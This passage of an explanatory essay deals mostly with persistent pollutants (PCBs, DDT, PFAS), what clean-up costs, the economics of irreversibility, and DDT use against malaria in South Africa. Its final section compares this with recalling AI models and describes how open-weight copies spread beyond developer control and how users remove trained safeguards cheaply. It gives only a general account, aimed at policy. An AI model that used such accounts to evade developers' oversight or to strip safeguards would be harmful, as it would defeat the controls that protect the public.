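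Dredging also stirs up mud, which can release PCBs that clean sediment had buried. Sometimes it is safer to leave the PCBs in place and cover them.

Montrose sent DDT waste into the Los Angeles County sewers until the early 1970s, and an estimated 1,500 tonnes ended up on the Palos Verdes Shelf, a stretch of seabed just off the coast. In 2009 the EPA decided to cover the most contaminated part with clean sand, but it then put the work on hold because new samples contained much less DDT than earlier ones. Nobody is sure how much of the missing DDT broke down and how much drifted away.

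More DDT lies further out to sea. For years, barges carried Montrose's acid waste to a basin about 900 metres deep near Santa Catalina Island. Scientists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, photographed corroding barrels there in 2011 and 2013. In 2021 a sonar survey found more than 27,000 objects that looked like barrels.

Old records that the EPA examined indicate that the barges mostly poured the acid waste straight into the sea, so lifting barrels from the seabed would probably recover little of it. A later survey found that many of the objects taken for barrels were munitions. The DDT is in the mud around them, much of it still in its original form after more than 50 years. Removing it would mean dredging the seabed at a depth of 900 metres, and no agency has started doing so.

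### Filtering PFAS out of water

PFAS that has reached groundwater or rivers is spread much more thinly. Engineers can pump the water through activated carbon, which many PFAS stick to, or through resins that swap them for harmless ions. Carbon removes PFOS and PFOA well and shorter-chain PFAS less well, while TFA passes through quickly.

The cost depends mainly on how much water has to go through the filter. Suppose filtering costs 10 cents per cubic metre and catches everything. To collect one kilogram of PFAS, the bill would be:

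| Water | PFAS per litre | Volume to filter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater under a badly polluted site | 100 micrograms | 10,000 cubic metres | $1,000 |
| A polluted drinking-water source | 10 nanograms | 100 million cubic metres | $10 million |
| North Atlantic surface water | 0.105 nanograms | 9.5 billion cubic metres | $950 million |

The first two concentrations are examples, and the third is the median that Savvidou and colleagues measured. Recovering one kilogram from the open ocean would require filtering about 9.5 cubic kilometres of water.

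In 2023 the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency estimated that removing PFAS from city wastewater and destroying it would cost between $6 million and $40 million per kilogram. Buying a kilogram of PFAS costs at most a few thousand dollars. In 2024 the environmental engineer Alison Ling estimated that removing PFAS from the environment as fast as people release it would cost between $20 trillion and $7,000 trillion a year. That range is too wide to be a useful budget, but even its lower end is about a fifth of the world's annual economic output.

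Filtering can still be worthwhile because it keeps PFAS out of the people who drink the water, even if it barely changes how much is in the river. US drinking-water limits work this way. Besides the limits for PFOA and PFOS, the EPA's April 2024 rule set limits of 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, and a combined limit for certain mixtures. The agency expected the rule to cost about $1.5 billion a year, and water suppliers have given higher estimates.

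The EPA may weaken its drinking water limits before they take effect. On 18 May 2026 it proposed to give suppliers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS (EPA, *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule*, 2026; Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). A second proposal would abolish the other limits. Neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026 (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026), so the 2024 rule still applied.

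The courts are considering the same limits. Industry groups and water suppliers challenged the 2024 rule, and in September 2025 the EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the parts the agency no longer supported. In January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing, which it held on 18 September.

Filters remove PFAS from water but do not destroy it. The used carbon has to go to a furnace or a landfill, and PFAS can leak out of landfills. Incinerators need temperatures above about 1,000°C to break the molecules down completely, and at lower temperatures they may release smaller fluorinated compounds. Newer methods include electrochemical cells and supercritical water oxidation, which heats water above 374°C under more than 200 times normal air pressure so that PFAS reacts with oxygen. These methods can destroy most of the PFAS in a concentrated liquid,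 but heating a whole river would take an impractical amount of energy. In October 2026 the EPA announced a strategy to promote technologies for dealing with PFAS (Merino, 2026, *EPA unveils effort to boost tech to handle ‘forever chemicals’*). Better methods would make hotspots cheaper to clean, but crews would still have to collect and concentrate the PFAS first.

Veena Singla, another of Melymuk's co-authors, said of such chemicals in 2022, "We just can't clean up the mess that they create." That is a fair description of the ocean, but it overstates the difficulty of cleaning up a leaking transformer or a polluted well.

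### Recovery without removal

Levels of these chemicals in people and animals have nevertheless fallen a great deal, mostly without any clean-up.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs in breast milk, Stockholm (nanograms per gram of fat) | 1,090 (1972) | 324 (1997) |
| PFOS in US blood (micrograms per litre) | 30.4 (1999–2000) | 4.3 (2017–2018) |
| PFOA in US blood (micrograms per litre) | 5.2 (1999–2000) | 1.4 (2017–2018) |
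| Bald eagle pairs, US outside Alaska and Hawaii | 417 (1963) | 9,789 (2007) |
| Peregrine falcon pairs, North America | 324 (1975) | At least 1,650 (1999) |

PCBs in the Stockholm milk fell by 70% in 25 years, halving about every 14 years. DDE fell faster, by about 95% over the same period. Sweden had restricted DDT around 1970, and spraying can stop at once, but old transformers and sealants kept leaking PCBs for decades.

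PFOS in American blood fell by 86% in 18 years, after 3M stopped making it. New carpets, clothes and food wrappers soon contained much less PFOS, and Americans gradually excreted what they had already absorbed. A person who takes in no more PFOS excretes about half of what is in their body within roughly three to five years. The excreted PFOS went into the sewers and is probably still in the environment, since nobody has observed it breaking down in soil or water.

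These blood measurements therefore show that people's exposure has fallen, but they reveal little about the dispersed stock. Health effects depend on exposure, which can fall quickly if most of it came from products, but much more slowly if it comes from food or water that past releases have contaminated.

Birds of prey recovered partly because of the DDT ban and partly because of direct conservation work. Once there was less DDE in their prey, eggshells thickened again and more chicks hatched. Conservationists also bred peregrines in captivity and released several thousand of them in North America, and stronger laws protected eagles from shooting and their nest sites from disturbance. Bird numbers therefore rose more than they would have from the ban alone, although releases would have done little good if the birds' eggs had kept breaking.

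The Stockholm Convention's second official evaluation also found that levels of many listed chemicals in people and the environment were low or declining. *Revisiting old lessons*, however, calls it "dubious" whether such policies have reduced global contamination or ever will. The milk and blood measurements contradict this for people in countries that acted early, but the doubt is more reasonable for deep mud, the ocean and the animals at the top of long food chains.

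### Where recovery has stalled

PCB levels in air, water and short-lived animals fell rapidly after the bans of the 1970s and early 1980s, but Melymuk and colleagues note that the declines have since slowed. In some animals they stopped. PCBs in the blubber of East Greenland polar bears rose between 2010 and 2013, reaching levels as high as in 1983, according to a 2016 paper quoted in *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology*. This may be partly because the bears ate more harp and hooded seals as the sea ice shrank. Those seals carry more of these pollutants than the ringed seals the bears used to eat.

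Killer whales are in the worst position because they live for decades and eat near the top of the food chain. A female passes much of her PCBs to her first calf in her milk, so the calf starts life with PCBs that may have entered the sea before it was born. Lulu, a female about 20 years old who had apparently never had a calf, washed up dead on the Scottish island of Tiree in 2016. Her blubber contained 957 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram of fat, more than 100 times the level at which scientists expect harm to marine mammals.

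In 2018 Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues combined PCB measurements from killer whales around the world with a model of how PCBs affect births and immunity. They found that PCBs threaten the long-term survival of more than half of the populations they studied. The high PCB levels in the whales were measured, but the forecast is uncertain because the model covers the next 100 years and takes its dose-response figures partly from other species.

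Long-chain PFAS kept increasing in some places after PFOS began to fall. Swedish researchers tested the blood of first-time mothers in Uppsala from 1996 to 2010. PFOS fell by about 8% a year, but PFNA and PFDA, which have nine and ten carbon atoms, rose by about 4% a year. PFHxS rose by about 8% a year, and much of that increase came from contaminated local drinking water. 3M's phase-out had no direct effect on PFNA and PFDA, which came largely from other companies' products. Governments added these two acids, among others, to the treaty in 2025.

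Chemicals that settled in mud or ice when concentrations in the air were high can also escape again when those concentrations fall or the climate warms. Swiss researchers reported in 2009 that PCBs and DDT in the sediment of Oberaar, a lake below an Alpine glacier, had peaked in the 1960s and 1970s and then declined, as expected after the bans. They rose steeply again from the late 1990s because the melting glacier was releasing chemicals that had fallen on it in snow decades earlier.

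Heidi Geisz and colleagues reported in 2008 that DDT levels in Adélie penguins on the Antarctic Peninsula had not fallen in 30 years, although most countries had stopped using DDT long before. They estimated that melting glaciers were releasing 1 to 4 kilograms of DDT a year into the coastal waters where the penguins feed.

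## What "irreversible" means, and whether persistence alone justifies restriction

The DDT now melting out of Antarctic glaciers will break down eventually, but nobody can collect it in the meantime. Whether its release was irreversible depends on how the word is defined. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 articles that made substantial use of irreversibility, reversibility or both, about three quarters of which gave no definition.

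### Impossible, too costly or too slow

Some changes, such as a death or the extinction of a species, are physically impossible to undo. Releases of PCBs, DDT and PFAS are not among them, because these molecules can be destroyed once collected.

People could undo other changes but will not pay to do so. Filtering one kilogram of PFAS out of the North Atlantic, for example, would cost about $950 million even at 10 cents per cubic metre of water.

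Some changes also reverse on their own, given enough time. If the DDE in a field had a half-life of 20 years, about 3% of it would remain after a century.

A change is practically irreversible if people could reverse it in principle, but not within a given time at a cost anyone will bear. Anyone who uses the term should therefore state the time and the cost. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential climate studies distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. DDE contamination of temperate soil is practically irreversible over a 20-year plan, because half or more of the DDE would remain, but not over 1,000 years. Nobody can name a date by which PFOS and PFOA will be gone.

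The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that reversibility may be a matter of degree, so the useful question is how much a reversal would cost. He also points out that every event, even an afternoon of tennis, is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. Some permanent losses, such as the removal of a wisdom tooth, matter so little that nobody takes special precautions against them.

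In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". PCBs provide an example of each. Oil that has mixed into a river will not separate out again, chloracne can scar a worker's skin for life, and a company cannot get back the money it spent on a PCB factory. Manson also asks whether the word only describes a change or partly evaluates it. The statement that 3% of the DDE will remain after a century is purely descriptive, but calling this irreversible damage implies that the field was better without it.

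### A lasting chemical and a lasting harm

A chemical can stay in the environment after the harm it did has largely healed. Bald eagles and peregrines recovered while DDE was still in the soil. Harm can also outlast the chemical that caused it, as when an organophosphate insecticide kills a farm worker within hours and is gone from the field within weeks.

Persistence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for irreversible harm. It matters because the source of harm remains after people have recognised the danger and stopped the release.

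| | Getting the chemical back | Time to disappear unaided | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs in a transformer | About $8 per kilogram | Decades or more, while sealed in | None unless they leak |
| PCBs in the sea | No practical method | Decades or more | May wipe out some killer whale populations |
| DDT and DDE in temperate soil | Feasible only at small, heavily polluted sites | Half of the DDE after more than 20 years | Bird populations largely recovered |
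| PFOS and PFOA in the ocean | Roughly $950 million per kilogram | Unknown | Depends on exposure, which has fallen in the United States |
| TFA in water | Passes quickly through carbon filters | Possibly centuries or millennia | Toxic to animals at high doses; effects on people uncertain |

None of the entries in the second and third columns is strictly impossible to undo. The killer whales are the clearest example of how a chemical that is only practically irreversible could cause an absolutely irreversible loss.

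Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two ideas in mind. The first is that the thing lost is unique, so no sum of money is equivalent to it. This describes the loss of a whale population well, but Sunstein says it does not imply any particular policy. The second idea, from economics, does imply a policy of paying extra to keep options open.

### The value of waiting

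Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the economic idea in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently that year. Arrow and Fisher imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserved the forest, they could still allow logging later, but they could not undo the logging once it was done. When they expect to learn more about the forest's value, waiting can be worth the loss of some timber income.

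The same reasoning applies to releasing a chemical. Suppose the release yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that the chemical is harmful, in which case it does damage of 50 in the second period. People learn whether it is harmful at the start of the second period, in time to undo the release if that is possible.

| | First period | Second period, if harmless (70%) | Second period, if harmful (30%) | Expected total |
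|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, can be undone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Release now, cannot be undone | 10 | 10 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

If people can undo the release, they should go ahead at once, because they gain 10 now and can recall the chemical if the news is bad. If they cannot, waiting is worth 7 on average and immediate release is worth 5, because waiting gives up the first benefit of 10 but avoids a 30% chance of losing 40. Immediate release would still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because its expected value is positive.

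Irreversibility does not always make waiting the better choice. With the same benefit and damage, releasing the chemical immediately is better if the chance of harm is below 25%, even though it can never be recovered. Above 25%, waiting is better, but immediate release still has a positive expected value until the chance reaches 40%. Between those two figures, immediate release would therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be a mistake.

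Adding a price for recall brings the example closer to real chemicals. If recall costs 10, releasing now is worth 17 − 0.3 × 10 = 14. If it costs about 33, releasing now is worth the same as waiting. At 40 or more, recall costs at least as much as the loss it prevents, so the release is practically irreversible even if the technology to undo it exists.

Waiting has value only if it brings information. The OECD defines the quasi-option value of a delay as the value of the information people gain by putting off an irreversible commitment. In the example, that information is worth 7 to people who have waited. Without it, they would gain nothing, because a release in the second period would lose 5 on average and they would not go ahead. The information is worth nothing to people who have already made an irreversible release, because they can no longer act on it.

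This is a serious limitation for PCBs. If Monsanto had delayed sales from 1929 to 1939 without doing research, it would have faced the same risk ten years later. Nobody would have learned that PCBs build up in eagles, because chemists had no instrument that could detect them at the levels found in eagles. Long-term animal studies would have taught the company more, and it could have started them at any time.

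Some harms appear only after a release, so people cannot learn about them by waiting. Economists call this dependent learning, and it can reverse the advice to wait. A small, closely monitored release may then be better, although testing PCBs in a few sealed transformers would have revealed little about their effects in the sea.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount released. But regulators often decide how much to allow, and benefits and damage can rise unevenly. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can then have the opposite effect. People who expect better information soon may take a larger risk now, because the information will help them limit the damage. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply that such exceptions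 are rarer than economists had thought. They argue that earlier papers mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the two real exceptions they examined are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own result, but anyone can check the algebra.

### The argument from persistence alone

Most chemical laws regulate persistence in combination with other properties. When Cousins and colleagues wrote in 2019, REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, required companies to estimate and minimise emissions of a substance if it was persistent, bioaccumulative (building up in living things) and toxic, or if it was both very persistent and very bioaccumulative. It imposed no such duty for a substance that was only very persistent.

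Cousins and colleagues propose that high persistence should be enough by itself, which they call the "P-sufficient approach". The argument runs as follows:

1. If people keep releasing a highly persistent chemical, contamination becomes widespread and long-lasting, and it keeps increasing.
2. As concentrations increase, so does the chance of harmful effects, known and unknown, from the chemical alone or in a mixture with others.
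3. Once somebody identifies the harm, reversing the contamination is difficult and expensive at hotspots and impossible in most of the environment.
4. Regulators should therefore act on high persistence without waiting for evidence of harm.

This argument depends largely on the possibility of unknown effects. A laboratory can test a chemical only for effects that somebody has thought of, and Cousins and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible effect. They cite Lovelock's mistaken verdict on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as an example. Persistence is much easier to establish in advance, so they use it as a proxy for harms that nobody can predict.

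The idea is older than their paper. In 1977 M. E. Stephenson warned that a persistent material with no detectable effects could still build up until the problem was out of control. 3M took the more conventional view in an internal document from the 1980s, which Cousins and colleagues quote. The company acknowledged that stability also meant persistence, but treated this as a concern mainly when combined with accumulation in tissue and biological activity.

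Their proposal is milder than a ban on every persistent chemical. It covers only the small share of organic chemicals that are highly persistent. Regulators would start by flagging a chemical and reducing its emissions. They would then sort its uses into essential and non-essential, and phase out the non-essential ones first.

### Essential uses

The essential-use test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Governments wanted to end production of those substances but could not replace all of them at once, so they exempted uses that met certain conditions. *The concept of essential use* (2019) adapted the test to PFAS.

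Cousins and colleagues call a use essential if people's health or safety depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. They call it non-essential if there is an alternative, or if the chemical only adds convenience or helps sell the product. A PFAS ski wax would fail this test, while a PFAS part in a medical implant might pass. Companies could continue essential uses but would have to limit emissions, collect used products and look for substitutes.

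The European Commission adopted a similar test in April 2024. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission defines concept of “essential uses” of harmful chemical substances*, a use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and there is no acceptable alternative. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The essential use concept* (2024) notes that the text had no legal effect by itself and was meant for use in future laws.

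The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, objects that the test doesn't make clear who would decide what counts as essential. It also warns that the test could lead to unjustified bans on large families of chemicals, including uses that pose no unacceptable risk. The first objection is fair, because people will disagree about whether something like a waterproof jacket is essential when it is a convenience for a commuter but safety equipment for a mountain rescuer. The objection about risk depends on regulators being able to measure the risk first, which Cousins and colleagues doubt.

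### Do stocks always grow?

The stock of a chemical in the environment eventually levels off unless the chemical hardly breaks down at all. Cousins and colleagues give a six-month half-life as an example of high persistence, and stress that they are not proposing it as a legal limit. If people release 100 tonnes a year of a chemical with a six-month half-life in air, water and soil, the stock levels off at about 72 tonnes after roughly five years. For PFOA, levelling off might take centuries, if it happens at all.

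The argument is therefore much stronger for PFOA than for a chemical just over the six-month mark. The amount produced also matters, because a laboratory reagent that companies make by the kilogram will stay rare however long it lasts. Regulators could account for both by making the rules stricter as half-lives and emissions increase.

### Are unknown harms likely?

Water, nitrogen and sand last far longer than PCBs, and their stability harms nobody. Cousins and colleagues leave such inorganic substances, along with metals, out of their argument. That is sensible, but it needs a reason other than persistence. A good reason is that living things have always been surrounded by water and sand but had never encountered PFOS before the 1940s. The argument therefore depends on the chemical being new as well as persistent.

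Synthetic polymers are a harder case because, although they are new and very persistent, their molecules are mostly too large for the body to absorb, and regulators have often treated them as low-risk. Cousins and colleagues think their approach could also cover polymers, because persistent materials can do physical damage. Animals die after swallowing plastic waste or becoming tangled in it, and a toxicity test on the polymer would not have predicted those deaths.

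PFAS also differ widely in toxicity. EFSA's acceptable intake for TFA, even after the cut in 2026, is about 22,000 times the limit it set in 2020 for PFOS, PFOA and two of their relatives combined. Cousins and colleagues accepted in 2020 that PFAS vary in toxicity and in how much they accumulate, but argued that their shared persistence was reason enough to manage them as one class. Judging them one at a time let DuPont replace PFOA with GenX, which is one practical reason to manage them together. But a class-wide rule treats TFA and PFOS alike, even though the evidence of harm is much weaker for TFA.

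To estimate from past cases how likely a persistent chemical is to cause harm, we need to know how many such chemicals have been released. Cousins and colleagues conclude from cases including CFCs, PCBs and PFAS that other highly persistent chemicals are very likely to do harm too, but these cases are famous because they went wrong. Suppose ten persistent chemicals have caused serious harm. If industry has released 15 such chemicals on a large scale, two thirds of them proved harmful, but if it has released 200, only 5% did. Cousins and colleagues do not give a total, so their claim of a "very high likelihood" goes beyond their evidence.

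The record could also be biased in the other direction. Scientists took decades to discover the harm from PCBs and PFAS, so some persistent chemicals that look harmless today may be harmful in ways no one has tested for yet.

The argument can survive a much lower probability than Cousins and colleagues claim. In the two-period example, let b be the benefit in each period, H the damage and p the chance of harm. Waiting beats a release that nobody can undo when

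p > b / (H − b)

With a benefit of 10 and damage of 50, the threshold is 25%. If the damage is 500, the threshold falls to about 2%. Persistence tends to increase H, because the same release keeps doing harm year after year. A regulator who thinks that only one in 20 persistent chemicals is dangerous could still reasonably hold back a new one, provided the possible damage is large and the delay will produce useful tests.

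### Is reversal always impractical?

The clean-ups of PCBs and PFAS support the claim that nobody can remove a persistent chemical from most of the environment. Cousins and colleagues cite an estimate that PCB contamination cost the European Union up to €75.3 billion between 1971 and 2018. But the claim does not apply to chemicals still contained in products or equipment. Destroying CFCs that are still concentrated in refrigerants or blowing agents costs about $4 to $6 per kilogram, whereas nobody can collect them from the air.

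How people use a chemical therefore matters as much as its half-life. Cousins and colleagues allow for this when they recommend keeping even essential uses out of widely dispersed products where possible.

### Precaution on both sides

The core of the precautionary principle is acting before there is proof of harm. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives one motive for such principles: governments have often ignored early warnings. The warnings about PCBs and PFAS are examples.

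Cousins and colleagues describe regulation based on persistence as prevention rather than precaution, on the grounds that experience already shows persistent chemicals cause harm. That evidence has gaps, so "precaution" is more accurate.

Philosophers and lawyers have two main complaints about the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, find all its versions vague and ambiguous. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds the Rio wording sensible but questions whether the principle gives any useful direction, because precautions carry risks too. Cutting fossil fuel use, for instance, may lead a country to build more nuclear power stations, which have their own dangers. He writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", because doing something and preventing it can each cause irreversible losses.

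The argument from persistence can be criticized in the same way, because its premises cover the harm a release may cause but not what people lose when they give the chemical up. The essential-use test is meant to account for that loss, and malaria control in South Africa shows how difficult the test can be to apply.

### South Africa gives up DDT and takes it back

South African health workers began spraying DDT on the inside walls of houses in 1946. By the 1970s they had apparently eliminated *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that prefers to bite people and rests indoors. In 1996 KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, two of the country's three malarial provinces, replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012) attributes the change to residents' dislike of DDT, which left marks on painted walls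 and which they associated with bedbugs. Deltamethrin, a pyrethroid, seemed to work equally well at the time.

Malaria cases in South Africa rose from about 8,750 in 1995 to 63,663 in 2000, when 453 people died. By then, researchers had found that *Anopheles funestus* had returned to KwaZulu-Natal and was resting inside houses sprayed with pyrethroids. The mosquitoes were resistant to these new insecticides and had probably come from Mozambique, according to *Mapping a Quantitative Trait Locus (QTL) conferring pyrethroid resistance*.

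KwaZulu-Natal resumed using DDT in March 2000 in houses made of mud, reed or wood, and continued using pyrethroids on painted and plastered walls. Malaria cases in the province fell from 41,786 in 2000 to 9,473 in 2001 and 380 in 2010.

Other things changed besides the use of DDT, so the sequence suggests but does not prove that giving up DDT caused the epidemic and that bringing DDT back ended it. *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group* links the rise mainly to the return of the mosquito.

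By 2000 the standard malaria drug cured only 11% of patients in a trial in KwaZulu-Natal. In January 2001 the province introduced a new combination, artemether-lumefantrine, which cured 97 of 98 patients in a later trial and made them much less likely to pass the parasite on. Southern Mozambique had begun its own house spraying three months before the new drug arrived. Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* that nobody can accurately divide the credit between the new drug and the spraying. They add that infections on Thailand's north-western border fell by 47% in the year after a similar change of drug, with no change in mosquito control.

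In *Exploring 30 years of malaria case data in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* (2004), Craig, Kleinschmidt and colleagues looked for factors other than climate that could explain the long-term trend in malaria cases. Drug resistance accounted for 56% of the variation in seasonal case totals, and HIV infection, which weakens the immune system, accounted for 85%. Each figure comes from only ten or eleven data points, and quantities that rise over the same years will correlate even if they are unrelated. HIV is unlikely to have been the main cause, because infection among pregnant women in the province kept rising after 2000 while malaria collapsed.

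The timing also raises doubts about how much of the rise in cases the insecticide explains. Cases nationwide rose by 67% in 1996, the year of the switch. Malaria in South Africa peaks between January and May, and teams spray just before the season starts in October. Much of that first rise therefore probably came before the new insecticide was on the walls.

The change of insecticide very probably made the epidemic worse, since resistant mosquitoes were living in the sprayed houses and DDT killed every mosquito in the tests. The failing drug probably mattered a great deal too. Mozambique had a similar experience with insecticides. *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2007) reports that the country replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993, resistance soon appeared, and DDT returned in 2005.

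### Which restrictions persistence can justify

South Africa gave up DDT for reasons other than a rule about persistence, and the Stockholm Convention has always allowed its use against malaria, but the case is still a useful test of the essential-use rule. In 1996 an official applying that rule would probably have classed DDT as non-essential, because an alternative appeared to work equally well. Four years later the same official would have had to class it as essential. Regulators therefore need to reapply the rule as conditions change, and someone must still be able to supply the chemical if it becomes essential again.

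Defenders of restriction can reply that South Africa reversed its decision and was spraying DDT again within four years, whereas nobody has been able to remove the PCBs from the Baltic in half a century. A government can usually lift a restriction it imposed too early, but it cannot recall a chemical that has already dispersed. This is a real advantage of restriction, but lifting a restriction does not undo the harm it caused while in force. Some of the people who died of malaria in 2000 might have lived if their houses had still been sprayed with DDT.

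High persistence is a good enough reason to stop widely dispersed uses of a chemical that people can easily do without, such as a stain-resistant coating on a carpet. If the chemical later proves harmless, little is lost, and manufacturers can go back to using it. High persistence is also a good reason to make companies track and contain the uses that continue. Where lives depend on a product, as they did on DDT in KwaZulu-Natal, persistence alone is not enough to decide whether to restrict it, and regulators have to compare the likely harm of using the chemical with the likely harm of going without it.

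## Which AI models can be recalled: hosted models and downloaded copies

Inspectors in Georgia could find contaminated transformers because the machines stood in known places. Recalling an AI model likewise depends on knowing who holds its weights. Only the developer and its business partners hold the weights of a hosted model, so the developer can end all use of it by shutting down the service. The weights of an open-weight model are on whatever computers people have copied them to, and nobody keeps a list of those computers.

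Withdrawing a hosted model also recalls it, unlike withdrawing PCBs, and companies do this routinely when they retire old models. Google Cloud lists a retirement date of no sooner than 8 June 2027 for Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Once the model is retired, customers who depend on it there can't keep a private copy running.

### How weights spread

Most people who want an open-weight model download it from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. The model's page on the site, *GLM-5.3*, last changed on 4 September and showed 442,064 downloads. The site's standard counter covers only the previous 30 days and counts requests rather than people, so a company that fetches the files for ten servers may count as ten downloads. The counter also excludes copies made from files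 that someone has already downloaded. The number of people who have GLM-5.3 could therefore be well below or well above 442,064. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models make up 41% of all downloads from the site.

Anyone who has the files can put them on another website, called a mirror, or share them through a network such as BitTorrent. In BitTorrent, each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Pirate Face, a site that lists AI models as torrents, exaggerates when it advertises links that "can never be taken down", because a torrent works only while somebody with the complete file stays online. But one such person is enough, and downloaders can use a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that they have received an exact copy.

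Large models need expensive hardware, which limits who can use a copy. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with most of its weights stored in 8 bits each. At that precision, a model with 700 billion weights takes up 700 gigabytes. Other people make smaller versions through quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a few values. At 2 bits per weight, the same model takes up 175 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a powerful workstation, although its answers are somewhat worse. Unsloth, a company unconnected with Z.ai, published one such version, *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, with instructions for macOS, Linux and Windows. A compressed file has a different checksum from the original, so a site that searches only for exact copies will miss it.

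Users make derivatives by compressing models, retraining them for new tasks, merging two into one, or removing their safeguards. Public sites host millions of models, many of which are altered versions of comparatively few originals (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). In July 2026, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is a small share of the site's models, but the count includes only those whose uploaders disclosed the removal.

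Hosted models can also spread if someone steals the weights, and a stolen copy would be as hard to recall as a downloaded one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025. They warn that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers, and that some developers have not publicly committed to protecting their weights.

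### What a developer loses with each copy

Toh and Jain, who want governments to restrict access to the most capable models, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts but not with a downloaded copy. The table applies their list to two real models.

| Control | Fable 5, hosted | GLM-5.3, downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days so that it can investigate | Z.ai sees nothing |
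| Blocking dangerous requests | Separate programs check requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can leave such programs out |
| Banning a user | Anthropic closes the account | There is no account |
| Repairing a fault | One update reaches everybody | An update reaches only those who install it |
| Ending use | Anthropic or the cloud company switches the model off | The copy keeps working |

People can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into a downloaded model, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai wrote that it would be unable to control how people modified GLM-5.3's weights once they were public.

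Toh and Jain infer that safety tests on the original model reveal little about its derivatives. This is true of tests that check whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a derivative may refuse far fewer. Tests of what a model can do are more informative about derivatives. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before releasing them in 2025, and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. But a developer can't test every alteration, and someone may later combine the model with tools that did not exist during testing.

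Users gain much of the control that the developer loses. They can run an open-weight model without sending private data to another company, and nobody can change or withdraw a model their work depends on. Hugging Face benefited from having an open-weight model in 2026, when it investigated a break-in on its own systems. Axios reports that safeguards on American hosted models blocked its requests for help, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

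### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called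 the directive unprecedented and cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Unlike a carmaker issuing a recall, the company did not have to find those people or ask them to return anything.

The suspension could not take back what the two models had already produced. In three days, users had received computer code, documents and reports of software flaws, and they kept all of it. This hardly matters for most purposes, but if somebody had used Fable 5 to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, they would still have known about it after the model was switched off.

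The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, lists the terms Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to contribute to standards for later models.

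### Was the order justified?

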